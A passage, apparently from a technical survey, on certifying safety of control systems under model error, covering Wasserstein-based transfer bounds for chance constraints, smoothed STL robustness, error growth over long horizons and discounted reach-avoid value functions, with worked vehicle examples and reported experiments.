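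Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, instead average the loss of coverage in conformal prediction over all levels between 0 and 1, each of which corresponds to a threshold on the scores. They show that this average is at most the highest density of the calibration scores times W1. For the braking vehicle, this means drawing the threshold from the model's distribution of gaps. The average difference is then at most 1.995 × 0.05, or about 0.100, and its actual value is 0.070.

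Even when the average difference is small, the probabilities can differ by more than 0.2 on a stretch of thresholds up to 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 m long, and the wall may lie in that stretch. Averaging over thresholds makes sense for a forecaster who may later want any level of coverage, but a vehicle has to stop before one particular wall, so the difference at that wall is what matters.

### The exact worst case

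Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, calculate the worst case exactly, which shows how much the ramp loses compared with the best possible bound. Kuhn and colleagues list this paper among the results that extended worst-case problems of this type from discrete to continuous distributions.

For a function f and all distributions Q within δ of P in W1, the result is

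sup E_Q f = inf over λ ≥ 0 of ( λ · δ + E_P sup over y of [ f(y) − λ · d(X, y) ] ),

where X has distribution P. We can read λ as a price per metre for moving outcomes. Someone who wants to make the expectation of f as large as possible moves each outcome X to whichever y gives the greatest gain after paying for the distance. The result holds under mild conditions, including that f never jumps downwards in the limit (upper semicontinuity), and it allows costs other than distance.

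Now let f be the indicator of an unsafe set that includes its boundary. Moving a safe outcome into the set gains 1 and costs λ times the distance, so it is worthwhile only if the outcome is closer than 1/λ. The net gain is max(0, 1 − λ · d(X, U)), which is the ramp of width r = 1/λ. The worst-case probability of a violation is therefore

inf over r of ( E_P g_r + δ/r ).

This expression is an upper bound for every r, and Blanchet and Murthy prove that the bound is exact at the best r.

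They also show where the best r lies. Setting the derivative with respect to 1/r to zero gives the condition

E_P [ d(X, U), counted only where d(X, U) ≤ r ] = δ.

Moving every outcome within distance r of the unsafe set into that set uses exactly the allowed W1 distance. The worst-case probability is then P(U^r), the model's probability of the inflated set.

For the braking vehicle, the condition is

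0.5 · [Φ(b) − Φ(−2.5)] − 0.2 · [φ(b) − φ(−2.5)] = 0.05, with b = (r − 0.5)/0.2,

where φ is the standard normal density. The solution is r ≈ 0.343 m, and the model's gap is at most 0.343 m with probability 0.217 (0.2166 before rounding). The table above reaches the same value by the other route, as 0.071 for the mean of the ramp plus 0.146 for the allowance δ/r.

The calculation also works with samples, such as 1,000 runs of the model. A W1 of 0.05 m then allows a total movement of 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 m. An engineer sorts the runs by gap, starting with those nearest the wall, and adds up the gaps until the total reaches 50 m. About six of these runs have already collided and add nothing to the total. The sum reaches 50 m after about 217 runs, which is the worst-case number of collisions, apart from sampling error.

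The formula for P(U^r) needs a small change if many runs have the same distance. A model that always stops 0.5 m from the wall has probability 0 of coming within any r below 0.5 m and probability 1 at r = 0.5 m. The allowed average movement of 0.05 m per run is enough to move a tenth of the runs to the wall, so the worst-case probability is 0.1. Blanchet and Murthy handle this case by choosing at random which of the equally distant outcomes to move. The expression with the ramp gives 0.1 without change.

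The main applications involve whole paths. An insurer might approximate its fluctuating reserve by a Brownian motion, because there are formulas for a Brownian motion's probability of ruin. The real reserve changes in jumps or along straight lines, so its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Brownian motion is infinite, but any good coupling of the two gives a finite transport distance. If the distance between two paths is their largest deviation, the worst-case probability of ruin is the probability that the Brownian motion falls to some level above zero, which also has a formula.

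So using the ramp does not loosen the bound when we know only the model's distribution and W1. The real vehicle's collision probability is 0.0122, and the whole difference from the bound of 0.217 arises because W1 does not fully determine the real distribution. For this event, a W1 of 0.05 m allows the same worst-case probability as a W-infinity distance of 0.343 m, since both lead to the same inflated set.

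We can also show directly that no other surrogate with the same Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound than the ramp. Let f be any function that is at least as large as the indicator and has Lipschitz constant L. Then f is never negative, and it is at least 1 on the unsafe set, so it is at least 1 − L · d at a distance d from the set. The ramp of width 1/L is therefore the smallest such function. If the model's distribution is only available through samples, the engineer should choose the width on one batch of runs and estimate the mean on another, because the width that looks best on a batch tends to have an unusually low mean there.

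### One-sided and centred surrogates

A bound on the mean of a surrogate limits the probability of a violation only if the surrogate is at least as large as the indicator everywhere. Cui, Liu and Pang (2021), in *Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Approaches for Affine Chance-Constrained Stochastic Programs*, build surrogates on both sides. Let Z be the amount of violation, so that Z ≥ 0 is the unsafe event, and let γ be the width. In the simplest case their surrogates are

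- above the indicator: min(1, max(0, 1 + Z/γ))
- below the indicator: max(0, min(1, Z/γ)).

The upper surrogate is the ramp, which begins to rise before the boundary. The lower surrogate is 0 at the boundary and reaches 1 at a depth of γ inside the unsafe set. As γ shrinks to 0, the mean of the upper surrogate tends to the probability that Z ≥ 0, and the mean of the lower tends to the probability that Z > 0. These limits differ by the probability that Z = 0, which is the probability of landing exactly on the boundary.

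If an engineer limits the mean of the upper surrogate to 1%, every design that passes also has a violation probability of at most 1%. Cui and colleagues call this set of designs restricted. Limiting the mean of the lower surrogate instead gives a relaxed set, which contains every design that meets the original requirement and some that don't. The engineer can therefore use the lower surrogate to rule designs out, but not to certify them.

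Some requirements need both surrogates at once. "In fog, the probability of a collision is at most 1%" is a condition on a conditional probability, and we can rewrite it as

P(fog and collision) − 0.01 · P(fog) ≤ 0.

To be safe, we have to overestimate the first probability and underestimate the second, because the second is subtracted. Replacing both with upper surrogates could let a dangerous design pass.

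After a transfer, the real violation probability is at least the lower surrogate's mean on the model minus W1/γ. In the braking example, this bound is negative for every width. The model's collisions overshoot the wall by so little that moving all of them to the safe side would use less than 1% of the permitted W1, so the real collision probability could be 0.

Optimisers often prefer a surrogate centred on the boundary. Chen and Ghattas (2020), in *Taylor approximation for chance constrained optimization problems governed by partial differential equations*, plan how much groundwater to pump from a set of wells while limiting the probability that low pressure damages the aquifer. They replace the indicator with the logistic function

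ℓ_β(Z) = 1/(1 + e^(−2βZ)),

which equals 1/2 at the boundary and becomes steeper as β grows. Just outside the unsafe set it overstates the risk, and inside the set it understates it.

These errors need not cancel. Suppose a vehicle overshoots the wall's position by 1 cm in 2% of its runs and otherwise stops 1 m short. With β = 10 per metre, ℓ_β is 0.55 at the overshoot and almost 0 at 1 m, so its mean is 1.1%. The vehicle would pass a limit of 1.5% on the surrogate although it collides in 2% of runs. In the original braking example, a narrow centred surrogate overestimates the collision probability, because the model has more probability just before the wall than just past it.

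A simple correction is to divide the surrogate by its value on the boundary. Since ℓ_β is at least 1/2 throughout the unsafe set, 2ℓ_β is at least as large as the indicator. For the vehicle above it gives 2.2%, a valid upper bound. The steepest slope of ℓ_β is β/2, so 2ℓ_β has Lipschitz constant β and

Q(U) ≤ 2 · E_P ℓ_β + β · W1.

In the braking example this is about 0.30 at the best β, compared with 0.217 for the ramp.

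Chen and Ghattas's algorithm solves the problem using the logistic function with a moderate β, then repeatedly increases β and solves again from the previous solution. After each round, it calculates the probability with the indicator itself rather than the logistic function, and compares the result with the permitted level. This approach is sensible when the model is trusted. However, increasing β eventually worsens a transfer bound, because the term β · W1 grows without limit.

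Another drawback of surrogates that stay between 0 and 1 is that they are nearly flat far from the boundary, so they give a solver little indication of which way to move. *Solving Chance-Constrained Problems via a Smooth Sample-Based Nonlinear Approximation* (Peña-Ordieres, Luedtke and Wächter, 2019) gives a small example. A solver has to maximise x while keeping x² − 2 plus standard normal noise at or below 0 with probability 95%, starting from x = 3. With the probability as the constraint, the solver took 6, 36 or 14 iterations, depending on the permitted range of x, and failed when x had no limits. With the 95% quantile of the same expression as the constraint, it took 6 iterations every time.

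Peña-Ordieres and colleagues optimise a quantile, which they estimate from samples with a smoothed indicator of half-width ε. This indicator is centred on the boundary, where it equals 1/2, so it doesn't certify anything without a correction. Shifting it outwards by ε would put the whole rounded ramp, of width 2ε, on the safe side.

### Convex surrogates and barrier functions

Without its cap at 1, the ramp becomes max(0, 1 + Z/r), which is convex in Z. It is still at least as large as the indicator, so its mean still bounds the probability of a violation. As Cui and colleagues note, minimising over the width leads to the conditional value-at-risk. To see the connection, suppose that for some r

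E max(0, 1 + Z/r) ≤ α.

Multiplying by r and rearranging gives E max(0, Z + r) − α · r ≤ 0. Apart from a limiting case at zero width, an r that satisfies this, and so a convex ramp with a small enough mean, exists exactly when the conditional value-at-risk of Z, its average over the worst share α of runs, is at most 0.

A convex ramp makes optimisation much easier when Z is convex in the design, but it counts deep violations as more than 1. On the braking model, its smallest mean is about 0.016, at a width of 7 cm, while the collision probability is 0.0062. Peña-Ordieres and colleagues report that the convex approach typically finds designs that meet the requirement but are not the best possible. The difference between the convex and capped ramps almost disappears once we add the W1 term. The best convex ramp then gives an upper bound of 0.218 on the real collision probability, compared with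 0.217 for the best capped ramp. The bounds are close because the transfer needs a wider ramp, which makes the few shallow collisions count for little more than 1.

A barrier function is also at least as large as the indicator, and its expected increase per step is used to bound the probability of a violation during a whole run. If the barrier function has Lipschitz constant L, and the one-step distributions of the model and the real system are at most W apart in W1 from every safe state, then its expected increase on the real system exceeds that on the model by at most L · W. Over N steps, this adds N · L · W to the bound on the violation probability. With L = 2 per metre, W = 1 mm and ten steps, this adds 0.02. A steep barrier function may therefore give a worse bound on the real system even if it gives a better one on the model.

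### Smoothing the min and max in STL robustness

Smooth robustness, which often appears in papers on STL, solves a different problem from smoothing an indicator. Robustness is already Lipschitz, so the basic bound applies without smoothing. But the min and max in its definition have kinks where two values are equal. Gradient-based optimisers work better without kinks, so smooth robustness replaces them with curves. The result is still a distance in metres, not a probability.

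The usual replacement for the maximum of m values a₁, …, a_m is the log-sum-exp function:

(1/k) · log(e^(k·a₁) + … + e^(k·a_m)).

The sum is at least its largest term and at most m times that term, so the result lies between the maximum and the maximum plus log(m)/k. For the minimum, we negate the values, apply the same function and negate the result, which then lies between the minimum minus log(m)/k and the minimum.

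Neither replacement increases the Lipschitz constant. The derivatives of log-sum-exp with respect to the m values are non-negative and add up to 1, so for every k, changing each value by at most δ changes the result by at most δ. We can therefore make k large without loosening the transfer bound, whereas increasing β in the logistic function does loosen it. For 1,000 samples and an error of at most 1 cm, k has to be about 690 per metre.

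The smooth minimum never exceeds the true minimum, so if a formula combines its predicates only with "and" and "always", a positive smooth value implies that the formula is true. For the five samples of the docking run, "always gap above 0" has a robustness of 0.15 m. With k = 10 per metre, the smooth value is 0.13 m.

The smooth maximum can overestimate robustness enough to make a violated requirement appear satisfied. Suppose the vehicle must come within 0.6 m of the wall at some time, but it stays 0.7 m away at all five samples. The robustness of "eventually gap at most 0.6" is −0.1 m, but the smooth value is −0.1 + log(5)/10, or about +0.06 m, which is positive even though the vehicle never gets close enough.

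One common remedy is to subtract log(m)/k from the smooth maximum, which keeps the Lipschitz constant at 1 and makes the result at most the true maximum. Another is to average the values with weights proportional to e^(k·a). An average never exceeds the largest value, so the sign is again sound. But the average can have negative derivatives, and its Lipschitz constant is about 1.2 for two values and grows with the logarithm of the number of values. A transfer bound for the average has to include this larger constant.

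We first rewrite a nested formula in positive form, because a "not" would turn an underestimate into an overestimate. If we then use underestimates for every min and max, a positive smooth value implies that the formula is true. With log-sum-exp, the errors add up over the levels, so the value for "always eventually", with 100 samples on each level, can be too low by up to 2 · log(100)/k. An engineer can avoid this loss by using the smooth version only to find a design, and then calculating its exact robustness with the ordinary min and max.

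## Long horizons: growing Lipschitz constants and value functions that jump

A learned model usually predicts one step at a time, so its error bound covers one step. The Lipschitz constant of robustness with respect to the signal doesn't grow with the horizon, but a guarantee for a policy also depends on how far the model's trajectory can drift from the real one during the run.

### From a one-step error to a trajectory error

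Fix a policy, and let K be the Lipschitz constant of the function that takes the model from one state to the next. We call K the closed-loop constant, because this function includes the policy's choice of action. Suppose that from every state, the real system's next state is at most e away from the model's. If the two trajectories are a distance D_t apart after t steps, the model's next step would leave them at most K · D_t apart, and the real system can deviate from the model by a further e. Therefore

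D_{t+1} ≤ K · D_t + e,

and if both trajectories start in the same state,

D_T ≤ e · (1 + K + K² + … + K^(T−1)).

With e = 0.01 m, K = 1.1 and T = 20, the bound is about 0.57 m, which is more than the mean gap of 0.5 m in the braking example. The table shows how strongly the bound depends on K.

| Steps | K = 0.9 | K = 1 | K = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.088 m | 0.20 m | 0.57 m |
| 50 | 0.099 m | 0.50 m | 11.6 m |
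| 100 | 0.100 m | 1.00 m | 1,378 m |

If K is below 1, the error never exceeds e/(1 − K), however long the run. If K is above 1, the error bound grows exponentially, so even a much more accurate model extends the usable horizon only modestly. With K = 1.1 and an available margin of 0.5 m, the bound stays within the margin for 18 steps if the one-step error is 1 cm, and for 41 steps if it is 1 mm.

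Asadi and colleagues prove the same formula for random systems, with W1 distances in place of e and D_T. For K they use the smaller of the model's constant and the real system's, because the derivation still works if the two systems are swapped. An engineer can therefore calculate K from the model alone. If the model is stable but the real system is not, the mismatch appears in e. For example, if the real system multiplies distances by 1.1 along a 1 m stretch of a line and the model multiplies them by 0.9, their next states differ by at least 0.1 m somewhere on that stretch, so e is at least 0.1 m.

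The formula is exact for some systems. If the model multiplies the state by 1.1 at each step and the real system does the same and then adds 0.01 m, the trajectories are 0.57 m apart after 20 steps.

Asadi and colleagues fix the sequence of actions in advance, but feedback can make K much smaller. Suppose the next position is 1.1 times the current position plus the action. For a fixed sequence of actions, K is 1.1. A policy that always chooses −0.3 times the position lowers K to 0.8, and errors of 1 cm per step then never add up to more than 5 cm. But feedback can also leave the closed loop with no finite K. This happens when a policy passes an obstacle on the left from one side of a line and on the right from the other, because the action jumps at the line.

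The W1 result also concerns the state at one chosen time, whereas a collision can happen at any time. Suppose the model multiplies the position by 0.9 at each step, and the real system does the same but also jumps 1 m to the right with probability 1/100. The one-step W1 error is 0.01 m, and the average deviation at any given time is at most 0.1 m. But the probability of at least one jump in 100 steps is 0.63, so the largest deviation during the run averages at least 0.63 m. Even with K below 1, the W1 distance between whole runs can grow with the horizon.

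### Composing robustness with the dynamics

When two Lipschitz functions are composed, their constants multiply. If changing a plan of actions by d changes the signal by at most K′ · d, and robustness has Lipschitz constant L with respect to the signal, then robustness changes by at most L · K′ · d.

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Ghosh and colleagues (2017), in *Tunable Reactive Synthesis for Lipschitz-Bounded Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications*, use the combined Lipschitz constant to search for a plan that satisfies an STL formula whatever an adversary does. Suppose a plan fails against some disturbance with robustness −0.3, and that constant is 2. Every plan less than 0.15 away then fails against the same disturbance, so the algorithm can discard them all at once. To guarantee that the search ends, it also discards some plans that succeed with robustness below a chosen ε.

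For linear systems we can calculate the constant directly. If the state grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, the state after 20 steps depends on the 20 actions with factors 1, 1.1, 1.1², up to 1.1^19, or about 6.1. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues take the largest factor as the constant, but this covers a change in only one action. If all the actions change by the same amount, the constant has to be the sum of the factors, about 57.

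Long horizons also make the search itself computationally intensive. With one action and one disturbance per step, the bound on the number of solver calls grows like (L · R/ε)^H, where L is now the combined constant, R the range of the inputs and H the horizon. Even with L = 1, R = 2, ε = 0.1 and H = 20, this is about 10^26.

### The best achievable margin

Instead of judging one given run, a planner needs to know the best result available from each state. Write s(x) for the signed distance from the unsafe set and r(x) for the signed distance to the edge of the target, positive inside it. The safety value of x is the largest worst margin that any policy can achieve:

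V(x) = sup over policies of inf over t of s(x_t).

The reach-avoid value also includes the target:

V(x) = sup over policies and times t of min( r(x_t), min over τ ≤ t of s(x_τ) ).

The reach-avoid value is the robustness of "outside the unsafe set until in the target" for the best available run. If disturbances act on the system, both definitions assume the worst ones. A positive value means the system can reach the target safely. Unlike the reach-avoid probability, this value is computed from continuous margins, so we might expect it to be continuous.

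Over a finite horizon T, the value function is Lipschitz. Let K now be the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics for a fixed action, and take a nearly optimal sequence of actions for a start x. From a neighbouring start y at distance d, the same actions give a trajectory that is at most K^t · d away after t steps. The margins up to time T, and therefore the two values, differ by at most K^T · d if K is at least 1, and by at most d if K is below 1. When K exceeds 1, K^T grows without limit as T increases, and over an infinite horizon the value can jump.

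For example, suppose a vehicle without working brakes starts near the top of a ridge, and x is its position in metres to the right of the top. At each step, x grows by a factor of 1.1. The unsafe set begins at a wall at x = 1, and the margin 1 − x is capped between −1 and 1 m. A vehicle that starts 1 mm to the left of the top rolls away from the wall, so its safety value is 1 m. A vehicle that starts 1 mm to the right reaches the wall after 73 steps, and x keeps growing beyond it, so its safety value is −1 m. The value jumps by 2 m at the top of the ridge, 1 m from the wall, even though the margin has Lipschitz constant 1.

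If we stop the run after T steps, the value just to the right of the top is 1 − 1.1^T · x. Its slope has magnitude 6.7 for 20 steps, 117 for 50 and about 13,800 for 100, so the constant K^T is the best possible here.

The jump makes the sign of the value sensitive to small model errors. Suppose the learned model subtracts an extra 2 mm at each step, which moves its balance point 2 cm to the right. The model then predicts that a vehicle starting at x = 1 cm stays safe forever, with a value of 1 m, but the real vehicle hits the wall after 49 steps.

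Control does not always remove the jump. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, consider the system

x_{t+1} = 1.01 · x_t + 0.01 · (u_t + d_t),

where the control u lies between −1 and 1 and the disturbance d between −0.5 and 0.5. The state must get below −1 without falling to −2. At x = 0.5 the strongest leftward control, reduced by the worst disturbance, exactly cancels the drift to the right. From any start between −2 and 0.5 the controller can succeed, and from 0.5 onwards it can't. The reach-avoid value drops at that point from about 0.5 to −1.5.

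Infinite horizons cause another problem, because the equation used to compute the value has more than one solution. The safety value satisfies

V(x) = min( s(x), max over actions of V(x′) ),

where x′ is the next state. On the ridge, the constant function −5 satisfies this equation too, since the margin never falls below −1. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, point out that algorithms which solve the equation by repeated updates therefore need the right starting guess. An algorithm that started from −5 would stay there and classify every state as unsafe.

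### Discounting the margins

Both problems have the same repair, which is to give later margins less weight. With a discount factor γ below 1, Li, Lee and colleagues define the reach-avoid value as

V_γ(x) = sup over policies and times t of min( γ^t · r(x_t), min over τ ≤ t of γ^τ · s(x_τ) ).

Trajectories from two starts at distance d are at most K^t · d apart after t steps, so their weighted margins differ by at most (γK)^t · d. If γK is below 1, this never exceeds d, so even over an infinite horizon V_γ has the same Lipschitz constant as the margins. In the example with the factor 1.01, this requires γ to be below about 0.990. The equation for V_γ also has only one solution, because each update multiplies the error in the current estimate by at most γ.

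*Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (Li, Gong and Herbert, 2026) proves the corresponding result in continuous time. A margin at time t is weighted by e^(−λt), where λ is the discount rate. Let L_f be the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, which now give the state's rate of change. The distance between two trajectories grows by at most a factor of e^(L_f · t), so the discounted value is Lipschitz if λ exceeds L_f. The result covers reaching a target while avoiding the unsafe set, even under the worst disturbance. It also covers stabilize-avoid problems, in which the system must settle inside the target, not just reach it.

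A continuous version of the ridge shows why the rate matters. Let the position grow at rate a · x, so that a vehicle starting at x between 0 and 1 reaches the wall after a time of ln(1/x)/a. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, define the discounted risk of a run as e^(−λt) if it fails at time t and 0 if it never fails. On the ridge this equals

x^(λ/a).

If λ = a, the risk is x, which is Lipschitz. If λ = a/2, the risk is √x, whose slope is infinite at the top of the ridge. In general, discounted risk is not guaranteed to be Lipschitz, because it depends on the time of failure. In the earlier pillar example, a sideways shift of 1 mm can change that time from finite to infinite, so the risk jumps.

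### What the sign still identifies

Discounting multiplies each margin by a positive number, which leaves its sign unchanged. For any γ, V_γ is therefore positive exactly when the system can reach the target safely in finite time. Li, Lee and colleagues prove this for open target and safe sets, as do Li, Gong and Herbert. In principle, then, the discounted value identifies the original reach-avoid set without erosion or an added margin.

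In practice, the sign of V_γ becomes hard to determine. In the example with the factor 1.01, a start 1 cm inside the reach-avoid set needs more than 500 steps to reach the target. Its undiscounted value is about 0.5, but V_γ is about 0.002 with γ = 0.99 and about 5 × 10⁻²⁵ with γ = 0.9. Li, Lee and colleagues warn that with a very small γ, numerical errors can turn such values negative, so the computed set leaves out states from which the system could succeed.

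Errors in the other direction are more dangerous. From a start at or above 0.5, the system never reaches the target or enters the unsafe set. The weighted target margin γ^t · r is always negative and tends to 0, so V_γ is exactly 0 at these starts. A neural network that approximates V_γ to within 0.001 could output a small positive number at any of them and so wrongly include it in the reach-avoid set.

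### What discounting does for transfer

Discounting also gives a transfer bound that doesn't depend on the horizon. If we apply the model's actions to the real system, the weighted trajectory error after t steps is at most

γ^t · e · (1 + K + … + K^(t−1)).

With e = 0.01 m, K = 1.1 and γ = 0.9, this peaks at 0.071 m, at 25 steps. So if V_γ on the model exceeds 0.071 m, the real system can reach its target safely, however long the run takes.

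However, late arrivals can't pass this test. If the vehicle can get at most 1 m inside the target, a run that arrives after t steps has a discounted value of at most 0.9^t m, which is below 0.071 m once t exceeds 25. Directly comparing the undiscounted margin with the undiscounted trajectory error also allows 25 steps. In general, any run that passes the discounted test also passes the direct comparison, because the weighted margin at each time must exceed a number at least as large as the weighted error at that time. Discounting makes the value easier to compute and learn, but it doesn't extend the horizon over which we can use a model to certify the real system.

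### Safety without a target

Discounting works less well for plain avoidance. If a run stays safe forever, its weighted margins γ^t · s(x_t) tend to 0, so their infimum is 0 no matter how far the run stays from the unsafe set. On the ridge with γ = 0.9, every safe start has value 0. The start 1 mm to the right of the top has value −0.0002, although a collision from there is certain.

Akametalu and colleagues therefore subtract the cap M from the margin before discounting, and add it back afterwards:

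Z(x) = M + sup over policies of inf over t of γ^t · (s(x_t) − M).

The quantity in brackets is never positive, so discounting always moves it towards the harmless value 0. Z remains informative for safe states, but its sign no longer separates them from unsafe ones. If Z is at most 0, no policy can avoid the unsafe set. If Z is positive, the state may still be doomed, because Z can exceed the undiscounted value V. To certify a state as safe, Akametalu and colleagues require

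Z(x) > M · (1 − γ^N),

where N is an upper bound on the number of steps before a run reaches its smallest margin.

On the ridge, Z fails badly if γK is below 1. With γ = 0.9, the margin's shortfall below its 1 m cap grows by a factor of 1.1 per step while its weight falls by a tenth, so the weighted shortfall is largest at the start. Z is then 1 − x, the present margin, and contains no information about where the vehicle will roll. With γ = 0.99, Z is negative for starts between about 3 mm to the right of the top and the wall, so it detects nearly all the doomed starts. But γK is now 1.089, and Z has no Lipschitz constant. The certificate doesn't help with either value of γ, because starts near the top can take arbitrarily long to reach their smallest margin, so no finite N exists.

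Akametalu and colleagues tested the method on a cart that can accelerate by up to 2 in either direction and must keep its position between 0 and 4 and its speed between −3 and 3. They used 2 time units as the upper bound on the time to the smallest margin. Certification then requires Z to exceed 18% of the cap at a discount rate of 0.1, and 33% at a rate of 0.2. As expected, the lower rate approximated the true safe set more tightly from both sides. Both rates are well below 1, the Lipschitz constant of the cart's dynamics, so the condition of Li, Gong and Herbert would not apply. The experiment did show the advantage of a unique solution, since starting the algorithm from zero everywhere instead of the usual guess changed its result by less than 0.0003.

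Reinforcement learning more often subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward when the system fails. Massiani and colleagues prove, for deterministic systems under mild assumptions, that some finite penalty makes the optimal policy both safe and optimal among safe policies, and that any larger penalty does the same. Late failures determine how large the penalty must be. If the weight of a future event falls by a factor of e every ten steps, a failure 73 steps ahead has a weight of 0.0007, so its penalty must be at least about 1,480 to outweigh an immediate reward of 1. Massiani and colleagues note that computing the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible.

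### Experiments with discounted reach-avoid values

Li, Gong and Herbert first examine a system simple enough to solve by hand. A point moves along a line at a speed of at most 1 and has to get within 1 of the origin while staying less than 2 away from it. It can do this from any starting point between −2 and 2. Here L_f is 0, so every positive discount rate satisfies the Lipschitz condition. But at a rate of 100, the exact value at 1.9 has a magnitude of about 3 × 10⁻⁴², and the computed values near ±2 have the wrong sign.

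A high rate also makes the solver stop too early. It stops once the values barely change between time steps, which took 85 steps at a rate of 1 but only 6 at a rate of 100. Li, Gong and Herbert need the intermediate results of at least 50 steps to build a controller for starts near ±2.

Li, Gong and Herbert found the same trade-off for a simulated car that moves at constant speed, steers towards a target and avoids obstacles while disturbances push it sideways. Raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 10,000 cut the computing time from 76 seconds to 1.9. The computed stabilize-avoid sets agreed for rates from 1.5 to 3 but became inaccurate from 5 to 20. The car completed its tasks at rates of 1.5 and 3, but at rates of 5 and 10 its trajectories ended before the target. They recommend a rate between L_f, which is 1 for this car, and 3 · L_f.

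Li, Lee and colleagues use neural networks instead of a grid, which allows more dimensions but gives no guarantee that the learned value is accurate. They therefore certify the learned policy separately. For a small ball of starting states, they simulate the policy without disturbances and calculate how far any disturbed trajectory could deviate from the simulated one, using the growth formula from the start of this section with an extra term for the size of the ball. If the simulated trajectory's margins stay larger than this deviation until it reaches the target, every starting state in the ball is safe. A slower certificate encloses the possible states more tightly by solving a series of convex optimisation problems.

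They tested the method on two overtaking tasks, one with racing drones (12 dimensions) and one with cars on a highway (10 dimensions). The table compares its success rates under random disturbances with those of the best competing method, in each case a constrained reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Starting states | Drones, best competitor | Drones, discounted value | Highway, best competitor | Highway, discounted value |
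|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned value is positive | 0.801 | 0.889 | 0.957 | 0.992 |
| Certified by convex optimisation | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.945 | 1.000 |

In the drone task, 11% of the starts with a positive learned value led to failure, so a positive learned value does not guarantee safety. None of the sampled starts in the certified set failed. The certificates covered only 15 steps for the drones and 30 for the cars, which limits how much the deviation bound can grow. If K were 1.1, an initial uncertainty of 1 cm would grow to 4 cm in 15 steps and to 17 cm in 30.

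Li, Lee and colleagues also flew real drones from 50 certified starts, and the controlled drone overtook its rival from every one. This count excludes a few crashes that they attribute to low batteries or position sensor failures. The certificate assumes a bounded disturbance in the other drone's acceleration and covers neither fault.
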